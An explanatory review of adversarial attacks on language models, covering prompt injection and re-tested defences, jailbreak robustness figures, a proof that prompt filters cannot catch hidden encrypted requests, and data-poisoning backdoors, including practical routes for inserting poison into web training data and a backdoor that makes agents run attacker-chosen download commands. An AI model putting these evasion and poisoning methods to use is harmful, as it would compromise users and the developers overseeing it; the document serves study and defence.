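A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so an attacker with the weights can still use gradients to compute how a small change in those numbers would affect the loss. However, the changed list usually matches no token, and switching to a real token often changes the numbers too much for the gradient to predict the effect. GCG, a gradient method for text, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. By comparison, ten steps of PGD were enough to fool ResNet-50 on almost every photograph in the benchmark.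 *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that gradient attacks on text are unreliable and that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error, the reverse of the experience with images.

Text also has no agreed measure of a small change. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing every word. A perturbation budget would not describe the threat anyway, since an outsider who writes a web page can put anything on it. Certificates like those for image classifiers only cover changes within a set radius, so they can't be applied without a budget. The correct output is often unclear too. Zaremba and colleagues found that even human judges often disagree about whether a reply breaks a content policy.

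Finally, the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens can mark where one part ends and the next begins, but the model learns to treat the parts differently only from examples, and nothing in the network enforces the boundary. A prompt injection can therefore work without looking strange. A person might understand the same instruction but would notice that it came from someone with no right to give it.

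### Images reopen the old route

Many chatbots accept pictures. An image encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers, which enter the language model alongside the lists for the text tokens and need not correspond to any word. An attacker who has the weights can therefore make the model give a chosen reply by running PGD on the pixels, just as they would to attack an ordinary classifier.

*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes one such attack by Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia at Florida International University. They made pixel changes too small to notice and tested the altered images on BLIP-2, a model that reads both images and text. The images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. BLIP-2 already gave some harmful responses without the attack, so little can be inferred about how well it would work on a heavily protected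 commercial chatbot. Such attacks can transfer between models, though. McDonald and colleagues recount that images other researchers had optimised against Google's Bard misled a version of OpenAI's o1 46% of the time.

Adversarial training helps here, as it does with classifiers. McDonald and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA, an open chatbot that reads images, on four benchmarks with manipulated images. The ordinary version averaged 1.0. A version with an adversarially trained image encoder scored 20.1, and one trained adversarially at every stage scored 61.5.

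### Twelve defences against text attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-tested twelve published defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed set of old attacks or an automated attack that took no account of the defence.

The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, an evolutionary search, and a language model that learned to write better attacks from its failures. It also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on eleven of the defences.

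| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add protective text or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screen the text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the model a second time on a different task and compare its actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

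The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needs a different measure, which is how accurately the model does the attacker's task instead of the one it was given. Under attack, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

The defences had done much better on fixed tests, where MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% and the prompting defences let through as little as 1% of attacks. Classifiers had trouble because many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace messages, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text.

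These attackers had a large computing budget, and when they attacked classifiers, they could see how suspicious each attempt looked to the classifier. An opportunistic criminal may have neither advantage, and the team accepts that classifiers can stop unsophisticated attacks. But people can do better than automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all.

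### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

The three training defences in the table failed because their developers trained on attacks prepared in advance, whereas adversarial training for images computes a new attack against the current network at every step. OpenAI now uses a method closer to the image one for text. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, itself a language model, that improves through self-play. OpenAI uses the attacks this model generates to train other models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and not to let text from outside sources redirect the task.

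OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. The preceding flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections, so it failed almost 14 times as often as Astra.

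Attack success rates against Anthropic's models have also fallen. The coding figures in the next table come from Digital Applied (2026), which takes them from the system card for Claude Fable 5. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives approximate figures for a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Test | Attempts | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
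| OpenAI, indirect injection | average per query | 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Anthropic, coding agent | 200 per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6: about 18% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.1% |

Attack success fell by a factor of about 18 in the first row, 5 in the second and 180 in the third. The rows are not comparable because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting differ. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

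An attacker can often try again and, as with false traffic signs, has to succeed only once, so the number of attempts matters. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 3.77% would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At 0.21%, the chance would be 19%, rising to 88% with 1,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some situations are much harder to exploit than others. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been nearly 100%. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a more restricted coding environment, so the rate depends on where an agent works as well as on how its developer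 trained it.

Another weakness of OpenAI's figures is that GPT-Red generated the test attacks, and OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of attacker. Such training can leave gaps, just as self-play made KataGo superhuman at Go without teaching it to defend a ring of stones. OpenAI tried to check for this in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused most of them. In separate tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

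These gains can also reverse. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its November 2026 models less resistant to jailbreaks than before, and that it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether writing more makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to manipulate, without adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer multiplied by 7. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained injected instructions.

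The success rate of many of these attacks approached zero as the models reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, perhaps because a model also needs some reasoning to carry out what the attacker wants. Longer reasoning helped less consistently with requests that might or might not break a content policy. The attacker could often word these requests so that an answer seemed acceptable, even when the model reasoned for longer. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack meant to make the model reason less.

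Reasoning helped much less with altered images. On pictures optimised against Bard, the longest reasoning shown lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model has to represent the input properly before it can apply a rule to it. They tested this on InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that reads images. Longer reasoning helped it little at first, but made it considerably more robust once they had given its image encoder some adversarial training. In one example, given a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the original model reasoned that the snout was missing and answered wrongly, while the robust version mentioned the snout 28 times.

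### Filters around the model

Developers also run classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes some that monitor the model's internal signals and can stop the model mid-answer. The safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier safeguards. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

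Safeguards also affect harmless users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, send the query to a weaker model, and sometimes catch harmless requests. If they triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at least 39 of every 40 affected sessions would belong to people who meant no harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version reports fewer false alarms and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that version's classifiers still block some harmless uses.

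A better filter might make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model, accepts nearly all innocent prompts, and runs much faster than the model. For some models, no such filter can catch every harmful prompt if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

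The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring the number r t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Here n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The person who chose them can first reduce the exponent to e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then compute rᵉ mod n, which gives the same result. With p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 10, everyone else needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The shortcut gives e = 16, and 2¹⁶ takes only four squarings. For large primes and a huge t, the difference is enormous, and the assumption is that nobody without the primes can avoid the long calculation.

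The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. People can word innocent prompts in many ways, so there is randomness in their wording. The attacker uses the digits to make these choices, and the result looks like any other innocent prompt.
3. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
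4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one. If it accepts innocent prompts, it accepts this one too.

A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails but not to this theorem, which requires the filter to accept innocent prompts. But the theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built one for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Ordinary chatbots do not search a prompt's wording for puzzles, although someone who poisoned a model's training might plant a similar hidden channel. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many real attacks a filter would miss. It does reflect a practical problem: a small filter that uses little compute may be unable to interpret something that the large model can.

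A filter on the model's answers might still recognise the harmful reply. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem about the limits of such filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In that proof, however, an answer counts as harmful because of an encrypted message hidden in it. They note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, so the result matters mainly for answers whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan.

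The theorems also cover only filters that can query the model but cannot inspect its weights or internal signals, so they do not rule out defences inside the model, such as the classifiers OpenAI uses to monitor a model as it writes. A prompt filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, but it would need about as much computing power to run, and its developer would have to make sure that nobody could manipulate it.

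### Systems that expect the model to fail

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. The NCSC pointed out that language models have no such separation, and advised developers to limit the damage an injection can do. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both are judgements rather than proofs, and they predate the results for GPT-6 Astra, but even a failure rate of 0.21% means that some attacks still succeed.

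Limiting an agent's permissions protects the user even when an injection succeeds. An assistant that summarises emails has to read them but does not have to send any. If it cannot send emails or pass information to outsiders in any other way, an injected instruction can still spoil the summary but cannot forward the inbox to a stranger. However, the assistant also cannot answer emails for the user.

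*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which keeps more of an agent's usefulness by separating control from data. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as one that finds the latest invoice, extracts the amount, and enters it in a spreadsheet. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount, but it cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules, which might forbid sending a private document to an address taken from an incoming email. Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the invoice.

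On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an agent without the defence completed 84%. The guarantees cover the agent's actions and the flow of data, but not the truth of what the second model reads, so a manipulated invoice can still put a wrong amount in the spreadsheet. The design is also less suited to tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, such as when a user asks it to do whatever an email requests.

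A system can prompt the user to confirm risky actions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for requesting confirmation of financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that required it. But when the model controls the confirmation step, an injection that changes its behaviour might also make it skip that step. Ordinary software can instead enforce the check by holding every payment until the user approves it. The user still has to notice that a payment is wrong, which becomes less likely with dozens of approval requests a day.

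## How does a small amount of poisoned data change a model?

Unlike the attacks on language models described so far, which work only through the input, poisoning changes the model's weights through the developer's own training program.

### General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

A poisoner may want to damage a model in general, make it wrong in a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor. The 2008 attacks on SpamBayes caused both general damage and errors in chosen cases. General damage is hard to hide because the model does badly on ordinary tests. A few chosen errors barely change the test results, but the attacker has to pick the cases before training. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, and the attacker can decide after training which inputs to add it to.

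Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). In one example, they took the training images for a US traffic sign classifier, added a small sticker to some of the stop signs, and labelled those images as speed limit signs. The trained network still recognised ordinary stop signs, but it classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Eykholt and colleagues later caused the same error in a network that had not been poisoned, but they had to compute stickers that exploited its existing weaknesses. A poisoner can choose almost any sticker, because the network learns to react to it during training.

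In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong such a trigger has to be. In their model, a single artificial neuron separates two classes, and the attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of the examples in one class and mislabels them. If the neuron can compute only a weighted sum, the minimum trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, as deep networks do, the minimum strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, when π is small, accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π², so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the attack. In experiments with handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, networks that learn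 features also needed weaker triggers.

Someone who checks the training data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 attack by Turner and colleagues that removes this clue because every label is correct. The poisoned images all belong to the attacker's target class and carry the trigger. Since the network could classify these images by their natural features and ignore the trigger, Turner and colleagues made those features less useful so that the network would rely more on the trigger. After training, adding the trigger to an image of something else can make the network assign that image to the target class.

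### About 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to assume an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly the length of 2,000 novels. Under this assumption, poisoning would become harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount,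 so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This is not very dangerous, but researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that a language model considers unlikely. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

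(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token in it had a probability of 1/20, and random text has a far higher perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text became noticeably worse.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one but was no less vulnerable.

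The effect varied less across model sizes with 500 poisoned documents than with 250. Charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones, so the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. Most of the models learned the backdoor after training on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

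Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, further on poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

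The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1, an open chatbot with 8 billion weights, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack's success rate roughly followed the formula

0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ),

where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Other formulas might fit the data equally well, so this one may not hold for much larger training sets. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the German switch worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. This range was the same for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

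*SilentCall* (2026) found the same for models that use tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned a hidden action, while their share of the data had no consistent relationship with whether the attack succeeded.

### Why more clean data offers little protection

A small amount of poisoned data is probably enough because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples that counteract the poison. For comparison, consider a spam filter that counts words, where "meeting" occurs in 500 of 10,000 legitimate emails and 100 of 10,000 spam emails. To make the word evidence of spam, an attacker must add 422 spam emails containing it, which raises its frequency in spam above 5%. If the filter learns from ten times as much mail, the attacker needs about ten times as many.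 But if the attacker uses a made-up word that occurs in no other mail, a few spam emails are enough to link it to spam, even if the filter also learns from a million legitimate emails without the word.

In a weighted sum, the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input value, so a training example without the trigger leaves the trigger's weight unchanged. But a deep network uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean text can still disturb a backdoor. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues also found that the German switch slowly faded when they continued training Pythia on only clean text.

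*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) offers some theoretical support. For the classifiers it analyses, a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction where the clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract it. A phrase that never appears in clean text would be an extreme case. The theory by Seddik and Seddik fits less well, because the required trigger strength still rises, even if slowly, as the poisoned share falls. The theory therefore does not imply that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

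Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoning.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an apparent exception, an attack that makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, and the post concludes that the percentage of poisoned examples matters rather than the number. That comparison alone is weak evidence, since 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been more than enough. But the conclusion would make sense for poison without a trigger, because clean examples of the same kind then train the model to do the opposite.

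### Does a harmful backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues' 72 models had not gone through the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the study does not show that 250 documents can make a finished chatbot dangerous. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English greatly weakened the German switch, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. Earlier results were mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived later training but that backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that harmful backdoors could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted theirs after the initial training.

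In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor through every stage of training. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This later training used example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks.

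The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and the other was ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the harmful command, averaged over three training runs.

| Weights | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 attempts |
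|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean later training therefore does not reliably remove a harmful backdoor. The poisoned models were as capable as clean ones, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. But the results varied a lot between runs. The 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-weight model is an average of runs that ranged from 24% to 84%.

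This attack also took far more poison than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded on any of the five models that Hu and colleagues trained. With 2,500, the largest model, in a single run, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger. Their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so these 2,500 contained about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. That amount of text reliably caused gibberish, but it was barely enough to cause a harmful action that had to survive later training. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour, and nobody has shown that 250 are enough for every kind of backdoor.

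### Getting poison into the training data

Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a particular text into the training data rather than writing enough of it, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed two practical ways to poison training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. One targets large image collections that are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. When the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and change what later downloads contain. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about 60 dollars. That share is around 40,000 of the dataset's roughly 400 million captioned pictures.

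The other method exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers use. An attacker who makes a false edit just before a snapshot can get it into the training data, even if Wikipedia's editors soon remove it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text could be manipulated this way. That text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text.

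Later work has looked beyond Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of that collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comments on ordinary websites. They also asked how much of this text survives the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality pages. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 web pages. When they replaced existing comments in saved copies of such pages with poisoned ones, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived the conversion to plain text. The filters for Dolma 3 then kept 5.5% of the pages. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore

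0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. However, most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 successful comments. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, for ethical reasons, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which would block some comments. They also examined online advertisements, but these were not workable because crawlers usually don't save the advertisement's text.

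Later training can weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues poisoned training text to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models had learned to follow instructions from clean examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Later training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was strongest in the largest model. One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger, so clean training could directly affect the preference it had created. But the studies also differ in their models, later training and measures of success, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the trigger explains the difference.

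### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Poisoned data can look unrelated to its effect, at least to a person. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. For example, a teacher that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. This works when the teacher and the student start from the same weights.

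The need for shared weights follows from how imitation changes a network. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ, which includes its fondness for owls. This changes the teacher's output on number tasks by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which those outputs respond to the weights. If the student learns to reproduce these outputs by reducing the squared error, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

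Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even though the lists don't mention owls. If the student starts from other weights, its outputs respond to those weights differently, and the argument no longer holds. It also doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will acquire.

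### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can turn poisoned data that seems ineffective into a backdoor. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it did not.

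The same effect appeared in three experiments that did not depend on hidden signals from a teacher. The table shows how often each model displayed the planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists by a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names no longer in use | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
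| Answers that game a test, with an instruction to do so | Gives harmful or hostile answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Labels a 5, 6, 8 or 9 with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third effect is the smallest, and the model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time before training. In the last experiment, the network almost always labelled a patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without the clean data. Adding the clean data made the patch also work on digits that had never carried it in training.

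Longer training did not explain the German answers. When Clarke and colleagues trained the student on only the 5,000 poisoned number lists, for as many steps as on the largest mixture, it still gave no German answers. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean data, produced at most 4% German answers. The effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, or when they replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data.

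Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the student could link German to either. The task makes up most of the text, so smaller weight changes are enough to link German to it, and training favours that link. It has little effect in an ordinary conversation, which contains no number task. Clean number lists contradict this link, and the name becomes the better explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that the student shows when a prompt contains the trigger is

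L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·C)),

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

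The formula cannot explain every result. A smaller model, Gemma 3, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The language-model experiments also used only two small models, which the researchers fine-tuned on data they had constructed, so it is unclear how often this happens when large commercial models are trained.

The effect of adding clean data depends on whether the poison has a trigger. If it has none, clean examples can contradict the trait it teaches. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which taking a quarter of the data from a teacher model without the trait almost stopped the trait's hidden transmission. If the poison has a trigger, clean data may instead teach the model to show the behaviour only when the trigger is present. In *SilentCall*, 36 backdoored models were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones,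 and 31 of them performed the hidden action on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the same batch with clean data.

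## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be found and repaired?

A developer can check the data before training, limit each example's influence during training, or examine the finished model. At every stage, the attacker knows the trigger, but the defender may not know whether there is one.

### Checking the data

The simplest precaution is to control where the data come from. Vassilev and colleagues recommend restricting who can change a dataset, recording where its contents came from (provenance), and using technical checks to confirm that nobody has altered the contents since. For example, if a dataset lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture next to its web address, developers can detect pictures that somebody swapped after buying an expired domain. The fingerprint does not help if the picture was already poisoned when the fingerprint was computed. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and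 colleagues point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, no single organisation can fully vet the public data and ready-made models it relies on.

Developers therefore also screen the training data. Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the spam filter SpamBayes, proposed training it with and without each message and discarding messages that lowered its accuracy. This works against poison that lowers overall accuracy, but a backdoor example would usually pass because it barely affects accuracy on clean data.

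Other filters look for outliers. They train a provisional network, record the output of an inner layer for every example, and look for examples that differ from the rest of their class. Suppose these outputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts poisoned examples by 5 in one direction. If a share π of the class is poisoned, the variance in that direction becomes

1 + 25 · π(1 − π).

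With 10% poison, the variance is 3.25 and the direction is easy to detect. With 0.1%, it is 1.025, which is hard to distinguish from the variance in hundreds of other directions. Each poisoned example is still five standard deviations from the average in the poisoned direction, but the filter has to find that direction first.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more poison makes an attack stronger but easier to detect. This trade-off can favour the attacker for language models, because in one experiment about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. If a filter caught 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker would need 2,500 to get 250 through, which is only about 0.0016% of the largest training set in that experiment.

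Vassilev and colleagues report that outlier filters have also failed against correctly labelled poison in malware classifiers. They also cite a more basic difficulty, identified by Khaddaj and colleagues, that without further assumptions a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. In training, a sticker that always appears with the label "speed limit" is as legitimate a clue as the number on the sign. Khaddaj and colleagues could find and remove the poisoned examples by assuming that the backdoor was the strongest feature in the data, but a careful attacker can try to make that assumption false.

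Screening for harmful content can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found training data that passed safety screening but still made a model misaligned, meaning it behaved in ways its developers did not want. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026), their summary of the experiments with German-speaking teachers, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues point out that checking each batch separately can miss poison that takes effect only alongside clean data.

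### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the damage without finding the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed formula that depends only on the example itself. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
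3. Let all k classifiers vote on each new input, and return the most common answer.

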